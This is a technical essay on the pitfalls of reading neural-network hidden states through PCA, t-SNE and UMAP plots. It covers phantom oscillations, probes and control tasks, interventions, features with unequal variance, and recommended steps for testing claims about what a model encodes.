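Each layer of a transformer adds to the vector it receives, so a path from layer to layer can also resemble a random walk. *The purposeful drunkard*, an online essay, argues that this resemblance reveals no pattern in how the layers process the data. That is true of the plot, but the network may still have learned something. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein followed the weights of an image network during training and found PCA paths that looked almost identical to those of random walks, yet the network reached 71% accuracy on held-out images.

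Recurrent networks often lose information about their earlier states, which weakens the effect. In a simple model of this, the state shrinks by a fraction $\alpha$ before each random step. With 1,000 steps, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found almost the same curves as for a random walk when $\alpha$ was 0.0001, visible differences at 0.001, and no recognisable curves at 0.1. The effect depends roughly on $\alpha$ times the number of steps. A network whose state shrinks by 1% per step could still produce an arch over 50 steps, because the product is only 0.5.

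The effect does not require thousands of dimensions. According to a reader's comment on *The purposeful drunkard*, the first component of a single random walk tends to explain at least 61% of the variance, whatever the number of dimensions or steps. The share is higher with fewer dimensions because PCA can also pick up chance differences between directions. Pooling many independent walks reduces the problem because they drift in different directions, but it does not help if all sequences drift in the same direction, as they do when the hidden state depends on position.

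The plot of averaged states from the metal-plate study shows only this shared drift. Steps in the same loading segment will be near each other in any state that changes slowly, so the match between the plot's clusters and the segments is weak evidence that the network distinguishes kinds of loading.

### Loops without a cycle

PCA can also produce oscillations from signals that contain none. Shinn (2023) calls them phantom oscillations and shows that they arise when signals are smooth or when similar signals are slightly shifted in time. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, compare PCA of smooth signals to a filter that keeps only low frequencies. Many different data sets look alike after such a filter, so it is hard to tell from a wave in the plot what produced it.

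The effect of a time shift is easy to derive. Suppose every hidden unit has a single burst of activity with the same shape $f$, but unit $i$ is late by a small time $\delta_i$. Its activity is

$$f(t-\delta_i)\approx f(t)-\delta_i f'(t).$$

All the hidden states then lie close to a plane. Their position along one direction is proportional to $f(t)$, which rises and falls once, and their position along another is proportional to $f'(t)$, which is positive during the rise and negative during the fall. The plot therefore shows a loop that returns to its starting point, even though no unit's activity repeats. *From Signals to Trajectories* (2026), a guide to such plots for recordings of brain activity, warns that shifted responses can look like rotation in this way.

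A random path can produce a full circle if it ends where it began. The waves then come in pairs with the same frequency and variance, and the first two components each explain about 30% of the variance. A hidden state that returns to a resting value at the end of every sequence could produce a similar picture. One trip round a circle is therefore weak evidence of a cyclic feature, while several trips with a constant period are much better evidence.

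### The curve in GPT-2's position vectors

Some curves come from the model itself. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding before the first layer. Ning and colleagues looked for the effect of these vectors in the middle layers by averaging the rescaled hidden states over texts and layers. Every pair of the first six principal components showed a clear curve along the sequence. Scherlis (2022) and Yedidia (2023) had already reported that the position vectors form a kind of helix.

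The PCA plots alone could not establish where this curve comes from, because any smooth path produces waves, and averaging over texts removes most of the variation that would hide them. The model's weights provide stronger evidence because they contain the vectors. A researcher can read the vectors without running any text and see that they form a curve.

LLaMA has no such vectors. It encodes position by rotating the vectors that attention compares, and its hidden states formed a different pattern. The first positions formed a long tail leading into a dense cloud of later ones, and the pattern disappeared in the later components. Ning and colleagues could not tell whether the rotations caused this. They suggest that the outputs of attention may also change less as the number of earlier tokens grows. If each output were an average over all the tokens so far, the tenth token would contribute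 a tenth of the average and the thousandth a thousandth, so the average would move quickly at first and then hardly at all. That would produce a tail and a cloud even without a representation of position.

### Separating real cycles from smooth drift

Given the random-walk result, a researcher can easily test whether a curve comes from smooth drift by changing the length of the sequence. The waves from smooth drift always stretch to fit the whole sequence, but a cycle that comes from the data or the model keeps its period. For example, if an arch produced by drift turns at step 500 of 1,000, it will turn at step 250 when the researcher runs PCA on only the first 500 steps.

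Another test uses distances in the full hidden space, without projection. For each lag $k$, the researcher computes the average squared distance between hidden states $k$ steps apart. This distance grows steadily with $k$ in a random walk and levels off if the state forgets its past. If the state has a cycle of seven steps, the distance drops at lags of 7, 14 and 21.

Simulated smooth noise provides a baseline for the plot. The researcher generates random series with the same length and number of dimensions as the hidden states, and sets their smoothness so that the distance between two points grows with the number of steps between them at a similar rate. The researcher then applies the same averaging, rescaling and PCA to the simulated series. If the resulting curves and explained variance are similar to the originals, smoothness is enough to explain the original curve.

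PCA ignores the order of the rows, so shuffling the time steps in the finished table of hidden states changes only the line that connects the points. Shuffling the input elements before they enter the model is more useful. If the curve remains, it comes from position or from the network's own dynamics, not from the order of the content. Shuffling the time steps separately within each sequence, then averaging at each new position, tests whether position has any effect. It cannot test whether the curve's shape is meaningful, because it destroys both smooth drift and real cycles.

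The order of the waves can also help distinguish learned structure from the effects of smooth drift. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) notes that phantom oscillations have a different frequency in each component, and that lower frequencies explain more variance. It plots the vectors that networks learned for each number of protons when trained to predict properties of atomic nuclei. Even and odd numbers separated in the first two components. Smooth drift would place neighbouring numbers close together, so it cannot explain this alternation.

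### How t-SNE breaks a path into pieces

t-SNE can break a continuous path into pieces, whereas PCA bends it. In the earlier trefoil example, three of five runs at a low perplexity broke a closed loop in different places. De Bodt and colleagues list t-SNE as a method typically used to show clusters, and methods like Isomap and PHATE for continuous structures.

The random walk shows why cutting the curve adds so little to t-SNE's loss. The squared distance between two states equals the number of steps between them, so t-SNE's affinities shrink by a constant factor with each step. At perplexity 30, that factor is about 5/6, and a state's neighbours are on average only six steps away. In a walk of 1,000 steps, the pairs on opposite sides of any one cut therefore hold about 6/1,000, or 0.6%, of the total affinity. If the random starting positions put two stretches of the path in different parts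 of the plot, joining them would lower the loss only slightly, so t-SNE may leave them apart. The pieces then look like separate states that the model passes through.

Ofner and Kern (2021) provide a good test of this in *State-Space Constraints Improve the Generalization of the Differentiable Neural Computer*. They trained a recurrent network with an external memory on tasks such as sorting numbers, using inputs of 5 to 15 numerals. They then ran it on inputs of 30 numerals and used t-SNE, at perplexity 50, to plot the 128-dimensional cell states from 64 sequences.

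On the sorting task, the states of the standard network moved steadily forward and never returned to an earlier region. Ofner and Kern also trained a version that squeezed every entry of the state into the range from −1 to 1. While it read the input, its states jumped between five clusters, one for each possible numeral. The standard network typically sorted inputs of up to 23 numerals with at least 95% accuracy, and the modified network sorted inputs of up to 45. Ofner and Kern suggest that the clusters work like a program loop that chooses an instruction according to the current numeral.

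These five clusters are unlikely to be pieces of a broken path. The numerals arrive in varying order, so the states return to the same cluster at many steps, whereas a path cut into pieces would visit each piece once. But the return may only mean that the state depends mostly on the numeral the network has just read. In the terms of Aitken and colleagues, the input part would then dominate the modified network's states, and the position part the standard network's. That is a real difference between the networks, but it is a weaker claim than saying that one of them has learned a loop. Ofner and Kern found similar clusters on a search task, but no improvement on longer inputs.

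The clusters that appeared while the network wrote its sorted output are harder to interpret, because the states mostly moved through them in order. A path broken into pieces would look like this, but so would real clusters for the numerals, since a sorted list contains all its zeros first, then all its ones, and so on. The timing of the jumps can distinguish the two. One list might contain four zeros and another nine. If the clusters follow the numerals, the states for the first list should leave the first cluster after four steps, and those for the second after nine. If the clusters are pieces of a path that depends on position, the states for both lists should leave at about the same step.

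The plots also do not establish why the standard network fails on long inputs. Ofner and Kern suspected that its states drift into regions it never reached in training. A steady path fits that explanation, but a t-SNE path can look steady whether the later states are slightly or extremely far from the earlier ones. A more direct test would use the original vectors to measure the distance from each state in steps 16 to 30 to the nearest state in the first 15 steps of any other sequence. A researcher could then compare these distances with the same measurement for states in the first 15 steps. If the later states are much farther away, the network has entered regions it did not reach in training.

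## Whether the model uses what the plot shows

Clusters can be real, learned and correctly named without affecting the model's output. Seeing a feature in a plot does not establish that a classifier can read it from the hidden states, and neither finding establishes that the model uses the feature to produce its output.

Suppose a network labels English and Spanish product reviews as positive or negative, and its last hidden vector $h$ varies in three perpendicular directions. The first coordinate is +5 for English and −5 for Spanish. The second depends on the length of the review and has variance 9. The third is +1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones. The network computes the score $w\cdot h$ with $w=(0,0,1)$ and answers "positive" if the score is above zero.

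A PCA plot of these vectors separates the languages, and a linear probe would identify the language without error. But moving a review from +5 to −5 along the first direction changes the vector by $\delta=(-10,0,0)$ and the score by $w\cdot\delta=0$, so the network does not use the language. Sentiment determines every answer, but like tense in the earlier PCA example, it varies too little to appear in the plot.

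A plot can also appear to show a feature that no classifier can predict from the hidden states. If a researcher plots six reviews and colours them by whether the reviewer's name starts with a vowel, a straight line may separate the colours by chance, as with the six phrases per panel earlier. A probe tested on hundreds of new reviews would do no better than guessing.

In a real network, many nonlinear layers may follow the hidden state, so there is no single $w$ to inspect. Researchers use interventions instead.

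### What a probe can establish

A linear probe computes a score for each class as $Ah+b$, where $h$ is the hidden state, and picks the highest. It can use every dimension of $h$, so it can find features that a plot omits. But it learns from labels, so some of its success may come from its own training. With 4,096 dimensions and 1,000 sentences, a linear probe can fit almost any labels perfectly, even random ones. Testing it on new sentences exposes most of this overfitting, but those sentences share many words with the training set, and a probe can memorise a label for each word.

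Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this memorisation in ELMo, a recurrent language model. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it wherever the word appeared. A probe can predict these tags only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its part-of-speech accuracy minus its control-task accuracy.

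| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the large nonlinear one learns random tags nearly as well. Its accuracy is therefore weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that this is because words are easier to identify in the first layer.

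Later work disputed the use of control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task gives "love" the same tag every time, although the word can be a noun or a verb. The control task is best solved by pure memorisation, so it differs from the real task in more than its randomness. The paper proposes comparing the hidden states with a simplified version of them, such as vectors that depend only on the word. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels given the hidden states. Memorising labels increases this number, so the researcher does not have to tune the probe for selectivity.

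Selectivity can also rank probes wrongly. The probe in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) predicted random tags with 74.48% accuracy, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. By this measure, it is the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggest the opposite. *Probing via Prompting* questions the assumption that success on random tags comes from the probe alone. Hidden states usually identify the word, which helps with any task that assigns one tag per word.

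Control tasks are still in use. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), presents them as a baseline for probes, and *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts them to account for position in the sequence. Its probes predict whether copying a hidden state from a chain of reasoning into another run will produce the right answer. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.263 AUROC in Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.284 in LLaMA 3.1 8B.

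Even a probe that passes every control shows only that the information is present. In the review example, a probe for language would pass them all.

### Equally important features with unequal variance

Ning and colleagues note that PCA assumes that variance corresponds to meaningful structure. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) tested this assumption in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, using networks that had to compute several features equally well. Their simplest network has four layers and takes 32 binary inputs. One output gives an easy feature, the value of a single input, and the other gives a hard feature, whether the sum of four other inputs is odd. The two features are statistically independent, and the trained network computed both perfectly on new data.

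In the layer just before the output, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for only about 5%. The PCA plot showed two clusters that matched the easy feature, and each cluster contained a mix of the hard feature's values. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the first two components of one network's states, the network still computed the easy feature perfectly but performed at chance on the hard one. Computing the hard feature required at least four components.

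They also checked that the network used both features. For each feature, they computed the difference $\delta$ between the hidden states predicted with and without it, then added or subtracted a multiple of $\delta$. This could flip the network's answer about that feature for every input without changing its answers about the other feature, except when the change to the hard feature was extremely large.

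The hard feature needed a smaller change, and the variances explain why. If a feature is present in half the inputs, its two average states lie $\lVert\delta\rVert/2$ on either side of the overall mean, so its share of the variance is

$$\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert^2/4}{\text{total variance}}.$$

A tenfold difference in variance therefore means that $\delta$ is about $\sqrt{10}\approx3.2$ times as long for the easy feature. The output layer can compensate by giving the shorter difference a larger weight.

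Part of the gap arises because the network learns the easy feature first. Training it on the hard feature beforehand narrowed the gap. A hard feature also has several possible intermediate steps, each of which may occupy its own directions. The gap disappeared when Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first and also counted the variance from every combination of its inputs. Features present in 10% of the examples also took up less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%.

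Similar differences appeared in encoder-decoder transformers trained to report eight features of a letter sequence. In the decoder, features explained more variance if they were simpler or came earlier in the output. But simple features do not always dominate. In a task with nested brackets, nesting depth explained the most variance in the encoder, and some image networks favoured shape over colour, the easier feature.

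t-SNE helped only up to a point. It showed the hard feature better than PCA when there was one easy feature, but with enough easy features, the hard one became difficult to find in t-SNE plots as well. A plot coloured by the wrong feature, or one that shows no groups for the right one, may therefore miss half of what the network computes.

Interventions do not fully solve this problem. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that people usually use PCA, regression or clustering to choose what to intervene on, so they may confirm one important feature and never test another. The paper also gives homomorphic encryption as an extreme example of how a feature can affect the output even though a simple probe cannot read it. This kind of encryption lets a computer calculate with data without decrypting it, so the data can determine the result while looking meaningless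 at every step. It is too slow for most uses, and neural networks probably use simpler formats, but it shows that a failed probe does not prove a feature is absent.

### Circles for days and months

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. The circles were usually clearest in the second and third principal components, because the first reflected how strongly the feature was active. GPT-2 had such circles, yet correctly answered only 8 of 49 questions like "Two days from Monday is" and 10 of 144 similar questions about months, when random guessing would get about 7 and 12 right. The circles clearly did not enable GPT-2 to do this arithmetic, though they may serve some other purpose.

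Mistral 7B answered 31 of the weekday questions and 125 of the month questions, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. To test whether these models use their circles, Engels and colleagues reduced the hidden states at the day's token to five principal components and trained a linear map $P$ from these to a circle. Day $\alpha$ belongs at the point $c(\alpha)=(\cos(2\pi\alpha/7),\,\sin(2\pi\alpha/7))$. If $W$ projects onto the five components and $\bar h$ is the average state, the new state for another day $\alpha'$ is, in essence,

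$$h^*=\bar h+W^\top P^{+}\big(c(\alpha')-PW\bar h\big),$$

where $P^+$ reverses $P$ as far as possible. This puts the state at the new day's place on the circle and sets everything else to its average. If the prompt asks for two days from Monday and the researcher moves the state to Friday, a model that uses the circle should now favour Sunday.

In the early layers, this change had almost the same effect as replacing the whole hidden state with one from a prompt about the new day. The circle therefore contains nearly all the information the later layers need to identify the day. Averaging removes any other copy of that information, so the test does not show that the unaltered model relies on the circle alone.

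#### How the model does the arithmetic

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that when Llama-3.1-8B is asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February. Many readers would infer a different method from the circle, in which the model adds two days by moving two places around it.

At layer 18, they found the part of the hidden state that holds the result and copied it from month questions into ordinary sums. When the numbers in the month question added to 14, making the answer February, the model tended to output 14. If it had moved around a circle of twelve months, the copied state would have represented only February, the second month, and could not have distinguished a sum of 2 from one of 14. Across all the month questions, the model output the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the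 time, and it never output a month. Copying in the other direction, from "6+8=" to a month question, produced February. A circle for the answer did not reliably appear at the last token until layers 22 to 25, after the model had done the addition.

Both studies can be right if later layers get the month from the circle but don't use the circle's shape in the calculation. An intervention like the one by Engels and colleagues cannot show whether the model uses the shape, because changing the circle would also change the answer of a model that converts August to 8.

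#### Whether the space between days has a meaning

Engels and colleagues also found that "very early on Monday" moved the state for Monday towards Sunday and "very late" moved it towards Tuesday. They took this as evidence that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (*Spokes, not a Ring*, 2026) reproduced the shift in Llama-3.1-8B, but it was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

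They then used prompts that end just before an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the hidden state halfway to the next or previous day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move outside the circle's plane, along the difference between late and early times, changed it by one to two hours. A random move of that size did almost nothing, so the direction of the move mattered, not just its size. The model does represent the time of day, but mostly in a different direction from the one the circular plot suggests.

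### A line in the states of a sentiment network

For recurrent networks, the update equation offers another way to test a plot. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, trained recurrent networks to classify reviews as positive or negative. In their main example, an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, the first two or three principal components explained about 90% of the variance, while an untrained network's states were spread over many more dimensions. As the trained network read a review, words like "amazing" moved its state one way along a line, words like "bad" moved it the other way, and neutral words had little effect.

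The plot suggests that the network keeps a running total of the sentiment so far. If so, the state should stay almost still wherever it is on the line when there is no input. To check this, Maheswaranathan and colleagues looked for fixed points, states that the update $F$ leaves almost unchanged when the input is zero. They searched for vectors $h$ that minimise

$$q=\frac1N\lVert h-F(h,0)\rVert^2,$$

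where $N$ is the number of hidden units. They found about 500 such points, which lay roughly along a line. The line also ran in the direction of the output weights, so moving along it changes the prediction.

The fixed points could have reproduced the shape of the plot for a trivial reason, because the search started from states the network had visited. If the network hardly changed any of its states, every starting point would count as a fixed point. The next test rules this out. Near a fixed point, the network is approximately linear, and a small displacement along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ shrinks to $|\lambda|^k$ of its size after $k$ words. The time it takes to fall to about 37% is

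$$\tau=\left|\frac{1}{\log|\lambda|}\right|.$$

In the slowest direction, $\tau$ was about 1,000 words, so 84% of a displacement would remain after 175 words, the average length of a review. In the next two directions, $\tau$ was about 100 words and only 17% would remain. Displacements in most other directions faded much faster. The slowest direction followed the line, along which positive and negative words pushed the state in opposite directions.

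This is much stronger evidence than the PCA plot because it explains how the network keeps the information and turns it into an answer. A smooth path through the hidden space could also produce a long first component, but it would not produce fixed points that line up with the output weights.

The line is only part of the mechanism. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) found the same kind of line in a network trained on an artificial task, in which "extremely" strengthens the next word and "not" reverses the meaning of the next four. The network handled these words with additional directions whose effects fade quickly, and a plot of the line alone could easily fail to show them.

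Two dimensions may also be too few for other tasks. According to *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), networks that sort texts into $N$ categories generally keep their totals in a shape with $N-1$ dimensions. For three categories the shape is a triangle, which fits in a plot, but for ten it has nine dimensions.

### Turning clusters into an automaton

If clusters of hidden states correspond to steps in a computation, the clusters alone should be enough to run it. Hou and Zhou (2018), in *Learning with Interpretable Structure from Gated RNN*, tested this with four kinds of recurrent network. Their t-SNE plots of 400 hidden states showed about 9 to 11 clusters for the three gated kinds. They then clustered the original 10-dimensional states with k-means and built a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads symbols.

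Each cluster becomes one state of the automaton. For every cluster and input symbol, the automaton moves to the cluster that the network's states most often entered next. The automaton outputs "yes" if it ends in a cluster whose centre the network's classifier labels positive.

One task was to recognise the sequence 0110 among all four-digit sequences of zeros and ones. The automata reached perfect accuracy with an average of 6 clusters for the simplest gated network, the minimal gated unit (MGU), and 14.6 for the LSTM. This is a weak test, because an automaton that rejects every sequence is right on 15 of the 16 possibilities. The second task, detecting three zeros in a row in longer sequences, was harder. Automata from the MGU needed an average of 13.6 clusters to reach 70% accuracy, and three of the five trained GRUs did not yield an automaton with 70% accuracy even with 200 clusters.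 So even when hidden states tend to cluster, a small set of clusters may not capture the computation.

An automaton's agreement with the network matters more here than its accuracy, because a faithful automaton should also reproduce the network's mistakes. On the second task, the automata from the MGU agreed with the network's answers more often than with the correct ones, so they captured some of the network's particular behaviour.

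Agreement still does not prove that the network uses the clusters, because two different procedures can give the same answers. A direct test would be to replace the network's hidden state with the centre of its cluster after every symbol and let the network continue. If the network's answers stayed the same, the differences within clusters would not matter to the output.

### Similar clusters, different forecasts

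*Multi-Scale Hypergraph Meets LLMs* (Shang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) shows what can go wrong when researchers judge a component by its effect on a t-SNE plot. The system uses a language model to forecast time series such as road traffic. Besides the data, the model receives three kinds of prompt: learned vectors, a description of the data and the task, and general instructions such as to reason step by step.

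Shang and colleagues removed one kind of prompt at a time and plotted the language model's outputs for the traffic data with t-SNE. The clusters were less distinct than in the full system when they removed either the learned vectors or the instructions, but looked much the same when they removed the description. They conclude that the description has a relatively minor influence but still matters, because the forecasts get worse without it. The table shows the mean squared error for three forecast lengths.

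| Prompts | 96 steps | 192 steps | 336 steps | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.365 | 0.372 | 0.385 | 0.374 |
| Without the description | 0.368 | 0.383 | 0.405 | 0.385 |
| Without the learned vectors | 0.373 | 0.379 | 0.400 | 0.384 |
| Without the instructions | 0.375 | 0.392 | 0.391 | 0.386 |

On average, removing the description increased the error by 3%, about as much as removing either of the others. For the longest forecasts, removing it increased the error by 5%, the most of the three. The differences between the three are small and might change with another training run, but they don't support the ranking that the plots suggest. A forecast depends on exact values, and the language model's outputs can shift enough to change those values while every point keeps roughly the same neighbours.

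## Choosing between PCA and t-SNE, and reporting the result

PCA and t-SNE preserve different things, so the better choice depends on the question.

| Question | Better plot | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Do the states form groups that nobody has named yet? | t-SNE | It places points by their neighbours, so it can show groups that differ only in directions with little variance. |
| How far apart are known classes? | PCA | Points are never farther apart in the plot than in the full hidden space. t-SNE can draw weakly and strongly separated classes identically. |
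| Which classes are closest together or most spread out? | PCA | It uses one scale for the whole plot. t-SNE adapts its scale to the local density and gives distant groups almost no affinity. |
| Which states are outliers? | PCA for a state far from all others; t-SNE for a small separate group or a state among another class | t-SNE pulls every point towards its nearest neighbours, however far away they are. |
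| What path do the states follow over time? | PCA | A linear map keeps an unbroken path unbroken, while t-SNE can cut it into pieces. |
| Where does a new state fall on an old plot? | PCA | The old mean and directions give its position. t-SNE has no formula for new points. |
| How do layers or training stages differ? | One PCA fitted to all of them | All the stages then share the same axes. Separate t-SNE runs produce unrelated layouts. |

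For several of these questions, a number from the full hidden space is better than either plot. PCA shows only the part of a group's spread that lies in the plotted plane. The total spread of a group $G$ with mean $m_G$ is

$$\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i\in G}\lVert h_i-m_G\rVert^2,$$

which takes one line of code and includes every direction.

New points added to a PCA plot need a similar check. If French sentences are added to a plot of English and Hindi ones, they might land among the English ones but still differ from them in the directions the plot omits. The researcher should therefore also compare the length of the omitted part of each new hidden state with the usual length for the old ones.

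Fitting PCA separately to each layer can make the layers look more different than they are. Suppose language has variance 9 and topic has variance 8 in one layer, and the two values are reversed in the next. The axes then swap, and the plot seems to turn by 90 degrees although the states have hardly changed. Fitting PCA once to all the layers together avoids this, provided that their vectors share a space. The layers of one transformer share a space, though the vectors in later layers have larger norms and may need rescaling. Separately trained networks generally don't share one, so it is better to compare their silhouette scores or neighbour lists.

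### How researchers choose in practice

*Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 136 papers that present visual tools for exploring data. t-SNE appeared in 75 of them and UMAP in 31, and 44% of the papers gave no reason for their choice of method.

The review sorts the uses into seven tasks. It rates t-SNE and UMAP as suitable for finding neighbours, clusters and outliers. It recommends PCA and multidimensional scaling (MDS) for judging distances between points, distances between clusters, class separation and cluster density. Most of the misuse was in these last four tasks, for which many papers used t-SNE or UMAP. About half of the uses of PCA and MDS were also unsuitable by this standard.

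Two coders independently read earlier evaluations of the methods and noted every claim that a benchmark, user study or case study supported. They then agreed on what was suitable for each task. Where studies conflicted, they gave more weight to stronger evidence and to claims that more papers supported. They also classified the 136 papers by method, task and stated reason, sometimes inferring the task from a paper's examples. Their initial agreement was 0.62, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and they settled the differences in three rounds of discussion.

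The review judged each method without considering its settings, because almost none of the papers reported them. A t-SNE plot at perplexity 5 counts the same as one at perplexity 500. A PCA plot counts as suitable for judging class separation even if it retains 5% of the variance and omits the direction that separates the classes, as in the tense example. The review's figures show how often papers used a method unsuited to their task, but it did not check whether the papers' conclusions were wrong.

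Jeon and colleagues also interviewed 12 researchers who use these methods. Eight had adjusted the settings by hand to get a plot that was attractive or easy to interpret, with well-separated classes or clusters. This is a serious problem if they then use the plot as evidence that the classes are separate. Three said they used UMAP because reviewers might object to a less familiar method.

In *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025) found that PCA was much more common than t-SNE or UMAP outside computer science, mathematics and engineering. They analysed the citations in 21,249 papers and closely read 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business. The number of dimensions in the data may partly explain the preference for PCA. Among papers that reported it, the average was 12 in physics and 19 in business,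 but 751 in chemistry and 2,186 in biology. Hidden states also have many dimensions, so they are more like the data in biology and chemistry, where nonlinear methods were more common.

Comparing several clusters was the most common task, found in 65% of the 71 papers, while only 7% discussed outliers. Many papers used the plot as an informal test. In one, researchers measured honey with an electronic sensor and took the separate clusters in a PCA plot as confirmation that the sensor could identify the flower the honey came from. PCA cannot create gaps that are absent from the data, so this is a fair conclusion about the honeys they measured, but they would need to test new samples to know whether it holds for others.

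Other papers first checked that a plot separated known groups, then recoloured it by a new variable to look for further patterns. The first step does little to validate the second, because a PCA plot that separates English from Hindi perfectly can still fail to show differences in tense.

In a chemistry study of 42 samples, PCA failed to separate three related plant species, so the researchers used a method that, unlike PCA and t-SNE, uses the labels to find directions that separate the groups. Such a method can separate groups even in noise, so its plots need to be checked on held-out data.

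### Which kind of outlier

Jeon and colleagues rate t-SNE as better than PCA for finding outliers, but Bergam and colleagues found that t-SNE placed outliers among the other points, while PCA mostly kept them apart. The two results concern different kinds of outlier.

The rating relies on a user study in which Xia, Zhang and colleagues (*Revisiting Dimensionality Reduction Techniques for Visual Cluster Analysis*, 2021) showed 60 people plots of eight datasets made with 12 methods. In the relevant task, the researchers marked one point near the edge of its class in red, and participants drew a line around the cluster they thought it belonged to. With t-SNE and UMAP, about 85% of the points participants selected were in the red point's class, the best results of the 12 methods.

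The study tested whether people can tell which group a borderline point belongs to, and did not include points far from all the others. The conditions also favoured t-SNE. All eight datasets had clusters that at least one method could show clearly, and 20 other people who knew the number and sizes of the classes had picked the best of five perplexities for each dataset.

To test outliers, Bergam and colleagues used the fraud records and two Gaussian groups with 1, 10 or 100 distant points added. t-SNE drew the added points as part of the groups. PCA showed them as distant, but they were scattered so widely that they made the two groups harder to see.

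Outliers that resemble each other can form their own cluster. In *Outlier Detection in Large Radiological Datasets using UMAP* (2024), 100 chest X-rays mixed in with X-rays of fingers did so. Each chest X-ray has many other chest X-rays as neighbours, so little pulls it towards the fingers, whereas a single odd image has only ordinary images as neighbours. The same should hold for t-SNE if the group is large enough, but at perplexity 30, each member of a group of 30 or fewer must also have neighbours from outside the group.

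t-SNE can also reveal a point whose neighbours belong to another class. In an example from *t-viSNE* (2020), a tool for inspecting t-SNE plots, an analyst notices a malignant case among benign ones and suspects an error in the projection. The original measurements show that the case really does resemble its benign neighbours. A Hindi sentence among English ones deserves the same check, since it might have the wrong label or contain many English words.

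PCA can miss a distant state too. A single outlier at distance $L$ from the mean of $n$ ordinary states adds a variance of about $L^2/n$ in its direction. In the tense example, the second plotted component has variance 9. With 1,000 sentences, an outlier in a direction of its own would appear in the plot only if $L^2/1{,}000>9$, which requires $L$ to be above about 95. Ordinary sentences are about 6 units from the mean, so an outlier 50 units away would be extreme but missing from the plot. Sorting all the states by the distance to their tenth-nearest neighbour in the full hidden space is a more reliable way to find isolated states.

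### Where UMAP differs

UMAP links each vector to its nearest neighbours and then arranges the points so that linked ones stay close. Van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Reviewer #2*, concluded that UMAP differs from t-SNE mainly in how it arranges the points, not in how it models the neighbours. According to de Bodt and colleagues, UMAP pulls neighbours together more strongly, which makes its clusters more compact. In their plots of Wikipedia paragraphs, UMAP separated the large topics more clearly, while t-SNE emphasised smaller ones, such as individual countries.

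Wider gaps in a UMAP plot therefore don't indicate that the hidden states are better separated. Bergam and colleagues found that UMAP also produced similar plots for the real blood cells and the impostor dataset, although the clusters changed position. Adding a single central point disrupted the UMAP plot less than the t-SNE plot. The table's advice on t-SNE is also reasonable for UMAP.

### Drawing the figure

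One of the 20 recommendations in the review by de Bodt and colleagues is to run no further analysis, such as clustering, regression or classification, on two-dimensional coordinates. For hidden states, this rules out training a probe on t-SNE positions. The probe would learn the plot's distortions, and its test points would not be independent of its training points, because t-SNE computes all the positions jointly. De Bodt and colleagues do cluster the plotted UMAP coordinates of the Wikipedia paragraphs, but only to label regions of the figure, and they warn against using those clusters for anything else.

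Other plotting choices also help prevent misreadings. Each PCA axis should be labeled with the variance it explains. t-SNE axes need no names and should have no tick marks, because tick marks suggest that the distances are measurable. Both axes of a plot should use the same scale. If two components have standard deviations of 5 and 3, and the software stretches each to fill a square, a gap along the second axis looks 1.7 times as wide as an equal gap along the first. Drawing the points in random order keeps the class drawn last from covering the others.

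The review suggests varying settings with a clear meaning, such as perplexity, and usually leaving technical ones at their defaults. Authors should say which settings they explored and put extra plots in a supplement.

### A procedure for testing a claim about encoding

Jeon and colleagues recommend four steps: identify the task, choose a method and a quality measure that suit it, use that measure to tune the settings, and check where the plot is distorted. Supporting a claim that a model has encoded a feature takes more work, both before and after making the plot.

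1. Write down the feature, the properties that might vary with it, and the result that would count against the claim.
2. Choose inputs in which the feature varies independently of these rivals. Take one state per sequence where possible, and set some of the inputs aside.
3. Fix the layer, the position in the sequence and any averaging. Check the lengths of the vectors, and remove or rescale extreme ones by a stated rule.
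4. Before drawing anything, compute the chosen scores in the full hidden space for the feature, its rivals and shuffled labels. Do the same for the raw input and an untrained network.
5. Draw the plot that suits the question. With PCA, look beyond the first two components. With t-SNE, start from PCA positions and try several perplexities and seeds.
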